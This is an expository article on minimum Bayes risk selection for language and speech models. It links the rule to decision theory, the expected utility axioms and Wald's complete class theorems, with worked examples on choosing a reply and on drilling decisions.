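# Minimum Bayes risk: choosing among a model's outputs by expected loss

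## The decision problem: candidates, references and loss

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection is a rule for choosing one output from a model that assigns probabilities to many. For each possible output, the rule averages how bad that output would be across all the answers that might be right, weighting each answer by its probability. The system then returns the output with the lowest average. The rule comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers have applied it to parsing, speech recognition, machine translation and, more recently, large language models.

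All of these systems produce a probability distribution over texts, but the user wants one text. A language model builds its text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways of getting a single output from such a model. One can draw at random, take the most probable token at every step, or use beam search, which keeps a few promising partial sentences and extends them. When there are several finished outputs, the normal practice is to return the most probable one, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) selection. This choice depends only on each output's own probability, so it is the same whether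 the runner-up means almost the same thing or the exact opposite.

Defining minimum Bayes risk (MBR) exactly requires a few terms. A *candidate* is an output that the system may return. A *reference* is a possible correct or desired answer used to judge a candidate. When researchers test a translation system, a human translator supplies the reference. When the system has to choose its output, the reference is uncertain, so a *reference distribution* gives the probability *p*(*r* | *x*) of each possible reference *r* for the input *x*. This is usually the model's own distribution, so the same sentence can be both a candidate and a possible reference.

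The *loss* *L*(*c*, *r*) is a number for how bad candidate *c* is if *r* is the right answer. The *utility* *u*(*c*, *r*) is a number for how good it is, and each is the other with the sign changed. The *expected loss* of a candidate is its average loss over the reference distribution:

*EL*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *L*(*c*, *r*), summing over all references *r*.

MBR selection returns the candidate that makes this as small as possible, or, which comes to the same thing, the candidate with the highest expected utility:

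MBR choice = argmin *EL*(*c* | *x*) = argmax Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *u*(*c*, *r*), searching over all candidates *c*.

"Argmin" means the candidate that gives the minimum, not the minimum value itself. Why the average is the right thing to minimise is a separate question.

Other fields use different terms for the same parts. In decision theory, a candidate is an act or decision, and a reference is a "state of nature", the term used in MIT's lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003). Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, call the set of candidates the hypothesis space and the set of references with non-zero probability the evidence space. The two sets are often the same in practice, but the definition doesn't require this.

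### A small example

Suppose an assistant has to answer a message asking when a meeting is. The model can produce four replies. Reply A is empty. The other three give the same answer in different words: "The meeting is on Tuesday" (B), "The meeting will be on Tuesday" (C) and "It's on Tuesday" (D). The probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. All four replies serve as both candidates and references.

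Let an exact match have utility 1. Sending any message when silence was right has utility 0, as does staying silent when a message was wanted. Among the three wordings, a mismatch has utility 0.8 between B and C, 0.6 between B and D, and 0.5 between C and D. The expected utility of B is then 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.57. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

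| Candidate | If A is right (0.30) | If B is right (0.25) | If C is right (0.25) | If D is right (0.20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.57** |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 |

MAP returns A, because 0.30 is the largest single probability. MBR returns B. The model puts a probability of 0.70 on some message being right, but this is split among three replies, each with a probability below 0.30, and MAP considers each separately. MBR combines them through the utilities, since a reader who gets B when C was the ideal wording still gets most of what they needed. MBR ranks A last of the four, behind even D, the least probable reply. B beats C by only 0.02. They are equally probable and equally useful in place of each other, so the whole difference comes from B being slightly closer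 to D.

The same calculation works with losses. If the loss is 1 minus the utility, an exact match has a loss of 0, and the expected losses are 0.70, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.525, so B is again the best. The added 1 doesn't change the ranking, because it raises every candidate's expected loss equally.

The choice depends on how the candidates' utilities differ under each reference, so adding the same amount to every candidate's utility doesn't change it, even if that amount varies between references. The MIT notes distinguish loss, which measures how far a decision fell short of the best decision in the same state, from utility, which can also record that some states are better to be in than others. Converting utility to loss means subtracting it from the utility of the best decision in that state, which depends on the reference but not on the candidate. For example, if every candidate gets a bonus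 of 5 when silence is right, because that state is better to be in, all four expected utilities rise by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 and B still wins by the same margin.

### Expected loss and Bayes risk

The example concerns one message, and an assistant answers many. Let δ be a whole policy, which returns the output δ(*x*) for each input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability of that input coming up. The *Bayes risk* of the policy is the average loss over inputs as well as references:

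*BR*(δ) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *EL*(δ(*x*) | *x*), summing over all inputs *x*.

Someone running the system would care about this quantity. The MBR rule doesn't include it, but choosing an output that minimizes the expected loss for each input also minimizes the sum. This holds because each input contributes one term, the weights *p*(*x*) are never negative, and the output chosen for one input doesn't affect the terms for the others. Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, state the same result for statistical estimation in general, where the best overall procedure can be found one observation at a time.

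Kempthorne's (2016) lecture slides, *Decision Theoretic Framework*, include an example small enough to check by hand. The owner of drilling rights can drill, sell the rights, or sell part of them. The probability of oil is 0.2. Drilling has a loss of 0 if there is oil and 12 if there isn't, selling has losses of 10 and 1, and a partial sale has losses of 5 and 6. Before choosing, the owner sees one of two rock formations. The promising one appears with probability 0.7 if there is oil and 0.4 if there isn't. A policy assigns one of the three actions to each formation, so there are nine policies. Kempthorne calculates the Bayes risk of all nine, and selling regardless of the formation has the lowest, 2.8.

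Considering each formation separately gives the same answer. Given the promising formation, the chance of oil is about 0.30, and the expected losses are roughly 8.3 for drilling, 3.7 for selling and 5.7 for the partial sale. Given the other formation, the chance of oil drops to about 0.11, and the expected losses are 10.7, 2.0 and 5.9, in the same order. Selling has the lowest expected loss in both cases. The two formations have probabilities 0.46 and 0.54, and averaging 3.7 and 2.0 with those weights gives the same 2.8 as before.

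The shortcut saves little work when there are only nine policies. With four candidates for each of ten inputs, there are more than a million policies but only forty expected losses to compute.

The argument assumes that the choice for one input doesn't restrict the choices for others. If the assistant could send only a fixed number of messages a day, each message would use up part of the allowance, and choosing separately for each input could exceed the limit or use the allowance badly. The guarantee also depends on which probabilities are used. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, define the Bayes risk under the true distribution, which describes translations of human quality. Nobody has that distribution, so they use a statistical translation model instead. The guarantee then applies to the average loss calculated from the model's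 probabilities, which matches the real average loss only to the extent that the model is accurate.

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Kumar and Byrne use "Bayes-risk" for the average loss over both inputs and references. Goel and colleagues call the average for a single input the "conditional risk", and Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, call it the "posterior risk". Bertsch and colleagues just call it "risk", a loose usage common in papers on text generation. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, write of minimising "the expected loss or the Bayes Risk" as if they were the same. Statisticians use "risk" for a third average, taken over observations with the state of nature held fixed. Schlüter and colleagues also object to the name "minimum Bayes risk", because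 Bayes risk is already a minimum by definition. These differences don't affect which output is chosen, but a reader comparing the papers needs to check whether an average is over references alone or over inputs too.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea that the most probable answer may not be the best one to give is well over a century old. O'Reilly's *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter, quotes an 1887 passage in which the economist Francis Edgeworth credits the idea to Gauss and Laplace. Edgeworth wrote that someone measuring a physical quantity is looking less for the value most probably right than for the one that "may most advantageously be assigned", given how often and how seriously a method errs.

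Abraham Wald turned this into a general theory in the 1940s. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses the term "weight function" for what later writers call a loss function, which gives the loss suffered when a given distribution is the true one and the statistician makes a given decision. Wald was particularly interested in weight functions that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Under this 0-1 loss, MBR selection and MAP selection are the same rule. According to the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, Wald's 1950 book covered both Bayes solutions, which minimise an average, and minimax solutions, which minimise the worst case.

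Textbooks then made the theory standard. DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970) covers it in nearly 500 pages. The MIT notes recommend James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory*, whose second edition dates from 1985, and a general text by Peter Bickel and Kjell Doksum, which covered decision theory in its last chapter in 1977 and in its first by 2001. Kumar and Byrne, and later Bertsch and colleagues, cite Bickel and Doksum's book for the MBR rule.

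An early use in language processing was parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree of phrases. Nearly all parsers in the mid-1990s looked for the tree most likely to be right in every detail, even when researchers scored the parsers by the share of phrases they got right. Goodman (1996), in *Parsing Algorithms and Metrics*, proposed choosing the tree with the highest expected score instead, and used a toy grammar to show that the two criteria can favor different trees. The grammar produces four equally probable trees, each with an expected 1.75 correct nodes. A fifth tree, assembled from the most reliable nodes of the others, has an expected 2.0 even though its probability under the grammar is zero, so the best candidate need not be a possible reference.

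Goodman did not think partial credit was always appropriate. If a flight database misreads "Find me all flights on Tuesday", it may wait until Tuesday before replying, and a mostly correct tree doesn't help the user. But someone who edits machine translations by hand benefits from each correct phrase. Across ten runs of Goodman's test with different training and test sets, choosing by expected bracket matches raised the average share of brackets consistent with the correct tree from 90.1% to 91.1%. This is a modest gain, but it removes about a tenth of the remaining errors.

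Speech recognition had the same mismatch, because the field measures systems by word error rate, while MAP maximises the chance that the entire sentence is right. The natural loss for this task is the edit distance, the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one transcript into another. Goel and Byrne (2000) used the rule's present name in their title, *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*.

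Kumar and Byrne brought the method to machine translation. They had a baseline system list 1,000 translations of each Chinese sentence, then used expected loss to choose what they call a "consensus" translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. They also tried several kinds of loss. Two of their sample translations, one a full sentence and the other only a long noun phrase, get identical scores on three standard word-matching measures. A loss based on the grammatical trees of the source and translation gives them different error rates, 65% and 92%. Later work, collected on the survey page *Minimum Bayes Risk*, replaced the list with the translation system's full search graph, which provided far more possible references.

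Bertsch and colleagues found in 2023 that few papers on language models applied MBR by name, but that several popular techniques were instances of it. Their main example is self-consistency, in which a model answers a question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and the system returns the most frequent final answer. This is MBR selection with a utility of 1 when two outputs reach the same answer and 0 when they don't. Two chains of reasoning that reach the same answer therefore have a utility of 1 even if they differ in every sentence. The most probable single chain may well end in an answer other than the most frequent one.

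## Why minimise the average loss: the link to expected utility

Each row of the example's table holds four utilities, which MBR averages into one number. It could have used the lowest or the median instead, but two lines of argument support the average. John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and later Leonard Savage started from preferences, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks options by expected utility, even without calculating it. Abraham Wald started from losses and looked for the policies that no other policy beats in every case.

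### Preferences between gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) studied preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each. They assumed four things about a person comparing lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*:

- *Completeness*: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* at least as good as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*.
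- *Continuity*: if *L* is better than *M* and *M* is better than *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- *Independence*: if *L* is better than *M*, then a mixture of *L* with *N* is better than the same mixture of *M* with *N*.

If all four hold, there is a utility function *u* over prizes such that the person prefers *L* to *M* exactly when *L* has the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive affine change, so the only other functions that work have the form *a*·*u* + *b*, where *a* > 0. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* points out that this makes the rule usable even for people who can't identify their utilities by introspection, because their choices between pairs of lotteries determine the whole function.

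The construction behind the theorem shows where the average comes from. The best prize has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any prize in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of winning the best prize in that gamble. By independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is.

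In the meeting example, the best prize is a perfect reply and the worst is a useless one. Depending on the reference, sending B may give a perfect reply, a useless one or something in between. The swaps reduce this to a single gamble with a 0.57 chance of a perfect reply and otherwise a useless one. Sending A reduces to the same kind of gamble with a 0.30 chance. Each expected utility in the table is therefore both an average score and the chance of a perfect reply that would make such a gamble just as good as sending that candidate.

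The axioms themselves need a defence, and the classic one for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to C, C to D and D to B will pay a little for each swap to a preferred reply, and will end up with the original reply and less money. Buchak describes the fault as internal, since this person likes every trade but dislikes their combined result.

### Where the probabilities come from

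Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Savage published a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In this theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. Savage illustrates this with breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, which leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. If the references are the states, a candidate is an act, and the consequence is what the user ends up with. According to Johanna Thoma, state-outcome matrices like the example's table have been standard since Savage.

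Preferences can reveal a probability. Suppose someone can choose to receive a prize either if silence was the right reply or if B was. If they choose silence, they consider it the more probable of the two. Savage proved that if preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function fits all such comparisons, together with a utility function that is again unique up to a positive affine change. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out a related system of five axioms and state its result in terms of loss: one action is at least as good as another exactly when its expected loss, given the data, is no larger. Replacing the unknown parameters with references gives the MBR rule.

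Savage's theory requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state, but "the user gets B" is worth 1 if the user wanted B and 0 if the user wanted silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard remedy, which is to describe the consequence more fully. For example, "a bathing suit at the beach" has a fixed value, although "a bathing suit" doesn't. Here the full description would be "B when C was wanted". But Savage also assumes that every consequence has a constant act, one that produces it in every state, and no act can produce "B when C was wanted" in a state where silence was wanted. Luce and Suppes objected to constant acts in general. Describing consequences only by their quality ("perfect", "useless") avoids the problem but assumes that a perfect silence is worth exactly as much as a perfect message.

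Decision theorists also disagree about how to define expected utility when choosing an act is evidence about the state. This dispute matters less here because picking a reply doesn't change the probabilities of the references, so the competing definitions agree.

### Wald's argument from losses

Wald takes the loss function as given and uses no axioms about preference. He compares whole policies by their average loss in each state, averaging over the possible observations. One policy *dominates* another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy is *admissible* if nothing dominates it.

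Kempthorne's drilling example is small enough to show what is left once the dominated policies are gone. Selling after the promising rock formation and drilling after the other one has an average loss of 7 if there is oil and 7.6 if there isn't. Doing the reverse has losses of 3 and 5.4, so it dominates. Three more of the nine policies drop out in the same way, and these five remain:

| After the promising formation | After the other formation | Loss if oil | Loss if no oil | Best when the probability of oil is |
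|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Sell | 10 | 1 | below 0.36 |
| Sell part | Sell | 6.5 | 3 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Drill | Sell | 3 | 5.4 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| Drill | Sell part | 1.5 | 8.4 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Drill | Drill | 0 | 12 | above 0.71 |

Each of the five has the lowest Bayes risk for some probability of oil, and the other four never do. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. Under certain conditions, every admissible policy is a *Bayes rule*, which minimises the Bayes risk for some probabilities over the states.

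The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose two coordinates are its loss if there is oil and its loss if there isn't. Choosing between policies at random fills in the space between the points, so the achievable losses form a convex shape. An admissible policy lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each state. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities under which the policy minimises expected loss. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give the proof for any finite number of states.

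The converse holds when every state has positive probability. If another policy dominated the one with the lowest Bayes risk, its probability-weighted losses would add up to a lower total, which is a contradiction. If a state has probability zero, the argument fails, because an improvement there doesn't change the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a point-sized dart, which has zero probability of hitting the exact centre of the board. A deal that costs $100 if the dart lands there, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected value of zero. Expected utility theory permits accepting it, although refusing is never worse and might be better. Similarly, if a model gives a reference zero probability, two candidates whose losses differ only against that reference have the same expected loss. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that a policy is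 still admissible if it is the only minimiser for some set of probabilities.

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) surveys the conditions. With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible policy is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule computed with positive probability on every state is admissible. This case includes MBR over a fixed list of references. With infinitely many states, the link between admissibility and Bayes rules is weaker. Wald's early proofs required a compact set of states (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) and a continuous loss. He relaxed both in 1949, partly to allow 0-1 losses, which are often discontinuous.

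Some admissible rules aren't Bayes rules. The sample mean, used to estimate the centre of a normal distribution, is admissible but doesn't minimise the Bayes risk for any ordinary probability distribution over the possible centres. It is the limit of Bayes rules as that distribution spreads out indefinitely. Such limits can be dominated, as Charles Stein showed for normal distributions in several dimensions. Every admissible rule becomes a Bayes rule under a looser definition of probability, provided losses have a lower limit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) show this in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, using probabilities that must add up over finitely many events but not necessarily over infinitely many.

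None of this determines which reply to choose in the meeting example. Each of the four replies is the only perfect one when it is the right answer, so none dominates another and all four are admissible. Reply A is best for someone sufficiently sure that silence is right. The theorem guarantees that some probabilities make it the best choice, but they needn't be the model's probabilities, or sensible ones. Similarly, always drilling is admissible in the drilling table even though it ignores the rocks.

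Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) presents these theorems as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known axioms. The theorems need no axioms about gambles, but the losses they start from are already averages, taken over the two rock formations in the drilling case. Someone who doubts that average loss is the right measure has no reason to accept those averages. Wald's argument is therefore better read as a reason to extend averaging from observations to states. Savage thought the analysis of admissibility led naturally towards personal probabilities, though he also called these views "evidently controversial" (Savage, 1972).

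### Changes to the utility that leave the choice alone

Both arguments leave some freedom in the numbers, as the bonus of 5 whenever silence was right has already shown. For the general case, let *EU*(*c* | *x*) be the expected utility of candidate *c*, and replace the utility with

*u*′(*c*, *r*) = *a* · *u*(*c*, *r*) + *b*(*r*),

where *a* is positive and *b* may vary between references but not between candidates. The new expected utility is

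*EU*′(*c* | *x*) = *a* · *EU*(*c* | *x*) + Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *b*(*r*).

The last sum is the same for every candidate, and multiplying by a positive number keeps the order, so the choice stays the same. When *b* is a constant, this is the positive affine change in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their theorem doesn't allow *b* to vary with the reference, because their lotteries can have any probabilities. It can vary here because all the candidates for one input are compared with the same references, with the same probabilities. For example, a bonus whenever silence is right would matter if the choice affected how often silence is right, but choosing a different candidate doesn't change that.

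One useful kind of loss is regret, a candidate's shortfall from the best available candidate against the same reference. The MIT notes simply call this loss. Minimising expected regret therefore gives the same choice as maximising expected utility. Suppose the assistant must send something, so that A (silence) is no longer a candidate but can still be the right answer. The expected losses of B, C and D are still 0.43, 0.45 and 0.525, and their expected regrets are 0.13, 0.15 and 0.225. Each regret is 0.30 lower than the corresponding loss, because no available reply could have avoided the loss when silence was right. The equivalence holds only for average regret, not for a rule that chooses by the worst regret.

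A term that depends on the candidate, by contrast, changes that candidate's expected utility and can change the winner. Suppose we subtract a penalty for each word, and A, B, C and D have zero, five, six and three words. At 0.05 a word, B's expected utility falls to 0.32 and D, with 0.325, overtakes it. At 0.06 a word, D falls to 0.295 and A wins with 0.30. Such a penalty is fine if the user values brevity that much, but it is a substantive preference, so a designer can't add it as a harmless adjustment.

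Multiplying the utilities by a weight *w*(*r*) that depends on the reference can also change the choice. The expected utility becomes Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *w*(*r*) · *u*(*c*, *r*), so the weight has the same effect as multiplying the probability. If the weight is 2 when silence is right and 1 otherwise, A's expected utility rises to 0.60 while B's stays at 0.57, so A wins. Equal weights would lead to the same choice if the probability of silence were 0.60/1.30, or about 0.46, instead of 0.30. The choices alone therefore can't show whether a system gives silence more weight or a higher probability. Savage gets a unique probability only by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which rules out such weights. A scoring method can also weight some references more heavily, even unintentionally, if it separates good and bad outputs more widely for those references than for others.

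### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Two evaluation scores can lead to different choices even if they always agree about which of two outputs is better against a given reference. If we raise every utility in the example to the 8th power, ones and zeros don't change, while 0.8 becomes about 0.168, 0.6 becomes 0.017 and 0.5 becomes 0.004. The four replies keep the same order against every reference. But the expected utility of B is now 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.168 + 0.20 × 0.017, or about 0.295, while A still has 0.30, so the system chooses A and stays silent.

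Raising the utilities to the 8th power changes the size of the gaps between them. Under the original utilities, a near-miss in the wording keeps most of the value of a perfect reply, so C and D add to B's expected utility. Under the new ones, a near-miss is almost as bad as a failure, so they add little to the 0.25 B gets from itself. At the 7th power, B would still have the highest expected utility, at about 0.308.

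The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. The best outcome is staying dry without an umbrella, the second best is staying dry with one, and the worst is getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, although the order of the outcomes hasn't changed.

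The average of an evaluation score is therefore meaningful only if the score measures strength of preference. Researchers who check only whether a score ranks outputs the way people do would rate the original utilities and their 8th powers equally. Daniel Bernoulli noticed the same problem with money in 1738. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing has an expected value of 10,000, yet a pauper would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, because the first ducats matter far more to him than the later ones. Likewise, the average evaluation score is a good guide only if each point is worth as much as the next.

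Choices between gambles can test this, by the same method that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to construct utilities. The fifth axiom of Sosa and colleagues explicitly matches any middling consequence to a gamble between a better one and a worse one. Suppose the ideal reply was B, and the user must choose between getting C for certain and a gamble that yields B with probability *q* and silence otherwise. If C is worth 0.8, the user should be indifferent when *q* is 0.8. Under the 8th-power utilities, the user should take the gamble whenever *q* is above 17%, accepting up to an 83% chance of no answer to get "is" instead of "will be". Hardly anyone would accept that. Many would want better odds than 80% too, which suggests that even 0.8 is too low for these two sentences.

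Further questions can test whether the answers are consistent. If C is worth 0.8 and D is worth 0.6, then D for certain should be as good as a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of silence, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A similar trade-off tests the stakes. Suppose one reply is perfect if silence is right and useless if a message is right, and another is the reverse. With equal stakes, the user is indifferent between the two replies when silence and a message are equally likely to be right. With double stakes on silence, the user is indifferent when the probability that silence is right is one third.

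### Allais and the independence axiom

In the best-known challenge to these theorems, the economist Maurice Allais (1953) disputed independence. Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize. In the first choice, a person can take $100 million for certain, or a gamble that pays $500 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $100 million on the rest. In the second choice, a person can take $100 million on tickets 1 to 11 or $500 million on tickets 1 to 10, and tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing either way. It seems reasonable to take the certain prize in the first choice and the $500 million gamble in the second.

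No utility function is consistent with both preferences. Let *z*, *y* and *x* be the utilities of nothing, $100 million and $500 million. In the first choice, the certain prize has the higher expected utility when 0.11*y* is greater than 0.10*x* + 0.01*z*. In the second, the $100 million option has the higher expected utility under the same condition. The two problems differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same under both options, so their contribution cancels.

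MBR has the same feature. B and C both fail if silence was right, so that reference doesn't affect the comparison between them, and it wouldn't if both succeeded there either. Someone with Allais's preferences may disagree, preferring the safer wording when everything else is secure but the bolder one when failure is likely anyway.

Savage replied that these preferences are irrational, however natural they feel. One way to argue for this is to imagine the choice in stages, an approach Peter Hammond developed into a general defence of the axioms. Suppose an official first announces whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, there is nothing left to decide. If it isn't, the remaining options are the same in both problems: $100 million for certain, or ten chances in eleven of $500 million. Anyone who sticks to Allais's preferences must choose differently in two identical situations, because of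 prizes that are no longer possible.

Buchak accepts the preferences as rational and replaces expected utility theory with a more permissive theory, which adds a parameter for the person's attitude to risk and includes expected utility as a special case. Others keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than just getting nothing, because of the disappointment. John Broome saw that redescription could make any preference seem rational, so he proposed allowing it only where the difference between the outcomes justifies preferring one to the other.

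Redescribing outcomes to include disappointment helps little when choosing outputs, because the person who reads a reply normally sees only that reply and can't be disappointed about a gamble they never knew of. The dispute between Savage and Buchak still applies, because a system's designer may reasonably care how its bad outcomes are distributed as well as how good it is on average. The theorems justify minimising the average loss only for someone who accepts independence.

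### One choice or many

An older argument for expected utility is based on long-run averages. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent repetitions of a gamble is very likely to be close to its expected value. Over 10,000 independent messages like the one in the example, the average utility of always sending B would almost certainly be between 0.55 and 0.59.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several weaknesses in this argument. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and it isn't clear why the results of imaginary repetitions should guide them. The repetitions also have to be independent, both in their probabilities and in how much each result adds to the total. Even then, the law makes the long-run result highly probable, not certain. Buchak reports that arguments for the axioms have replaced such justifications. The axioms don't depend on repetition,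 so they apply equally to one message or many.

The long-run argument suits an assistant that answers messages all day better than it suits most people, because the assistant makes many similar choices rather than a few large ones. The argument is weakest in assuming independence, since one model produces all the probabilities and its errors tend to recur. Suppose silence is really right 50% of the time instead of 30%, and the other three references keep their proportions. Then B's true expected utility is about 0.41 and A's is 0.50. The system still sends B, so over many messages it reliably loses an average of about 0.09 per message compared with sending A.

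### Whose beliefs and preferences?

The representation theorems derive probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. MBR does the reverse, using probabilities from a model and utilities from an evaluation score to rank candidates. Its choices are therefore coherent by construction, so coherence is a weak requirement. The 8th-power utilities satisfy it, and so does MAP selection, which minimises expected 0-1 loss.

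Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. It can mean that one's choices should maximise the expectation of some utility function or other, or that they should maximise the expectation of the utility function one actually has. An MBR system always satisfies the first reading, but it satisfies the second for its users only if the score reflects what they want.

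Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg raise a similar doubt about people. They argue that someone who behaves as if maximising expected utility needn't have the corresponding beliefs and desires, because other descriptions would fit the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of such preferences. This reply gives little help with MBR, because the designer chose the probabilities and the score, so there is no need to infer them from behaviour.

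A more practical defence doesn't depend on the model having beliefs. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, whatever goes on inside it. Robert and Rousseau similarly hold that, in Bayesian methods generally, the model needn't be true and statisticians can evaluate its results under a different model. On this view, the probabilities and the score are working assumptions, which designers can test against real references and users' judgements.

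The test has to come from outside the model, as Polson and Zantedeschi show with a forecaster that predicts each coin toss from the share of heads so far. By its own probabilities this forecaster is consistent, since its expected next forecast always equals its current one. But after three heads in three tosses, it gives tails a probability of zero. If tails is possible, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual result approaches zero, the forecaster's expected loss is then infinite. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives tails a probability of one in eight and makes the expected loss finite, whatever the coin's true bias.

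## When the most probable output is also the best choice

MAP and minimum Bayes risk always choose the same output under 0-1 loss. Under many other losses, they also do so when one output is probable enough. In these cases, computing a loss for every pair of candidate and reference is wasted effort.

### The loss that makes MAP correct

Since 0-1 loss treats every inexact answer as equally bad, a candidate's expected loss is the total probability of all the other references:

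*EL*(*c* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) = 1 − *p*(*c* | *x*), summing over all references *r* other than *c*.

The candidate with the lowest expected loss is therefore the most probable one. The course notes *Maximum a Posteriori Classifier* derive the rule the same way for programs that sort inputs into classes. In the meeting example, the expected 0-1 losses of A, B, C and D are 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, so the best choice is A (silence).

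Averaged over many inputs, 0-1 loss is the error rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) treats the error rate as a special case of expected loss, which it calls expected cost, where every error has a loss of 1. Another special case is the balanced error rate, where the loss for an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the true class. Suppose 10% of messages are spam and a filter gives one message a 0.3 probability of being spam. Under MAP, the filter lets it through. Under the balanced error rate, the expected loss is proportional to 0.3/0.1 = 3 for letting it through and 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for blocking it, so the filter should block it. MAP can therefore be the wrong choice even when there is no partial credit, if errors are worse for some right answers than for others.

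The term "maximum a posteriori" (MAP) means most probable after seeing the evidence, and it fits some systems better than others. A traditional speech recogniser starts with prior probabilities for sentences and uses Bayes' rule to update them according to how well each sentence explains the sound. A neural translation system or chatbot computes *p*(*r* | *x*) directly, without a prior over outputs to update, so what people call its MAP output is the mode of its distribution.

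### When one output has at least half the probability

Now suppose the loss gives partial credit but is also a metric. This means that it is zero only for identical outputs, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the loss between two outputs is never more than the sum of their losses to a third. If some output *m* has a probability of at least one half, no candidate has a lower expected loss than *m*, whichever metric we use.

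To prove this, we compare *m* with a rival *c*, one reference at a time. If *m* is the right answer, choosing *c* costs an extra *L*(*c*, *m*). If some other *r* is right, choosing *c* may save something, but the triangle inequality limits how much. Since *L*(*m*, *r*) is at most *L*(*m*, *c*) + *L*(*c*, *r*), the saving is at most *L*(*m*, *c*), which by symmetry equals the extra cost in the first case. The extra cost has probability *p*(*m*), and the saving has at most the remaining probability, so

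*EL*(*c* | *x*) − *EL*(*m* | *x*) ≥ (2*p*(*m*) − 1) · *L*(*c*, *m*).

The right side can't be negative if *p*(*m*) is at least one half. It is positive for every rival if *p*(*m*) is above one half, so *m* is then the only best choice. At exactly one half, other outputs can tie with *m*.

The losses in the meeting example form a metric, so A is sure to be the best choice if its probability reaches 0.50. If we raise A's probability and shrink the other three in proportion, B's expected utility remains 0.57/0.70, or about 0.814, times their combined probability. A overtakes B when its probability reaches about 0.449, so the one-half condition is sufficient but not necessary.

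No lower threshold would work for every metric, though. If the three wordings were almost interchangeable, with a loss of only 0.01 between any two of them, A would need a probability of about 0.498 to be the best choice, because the three would count almost as a single output with all the remaining probability.

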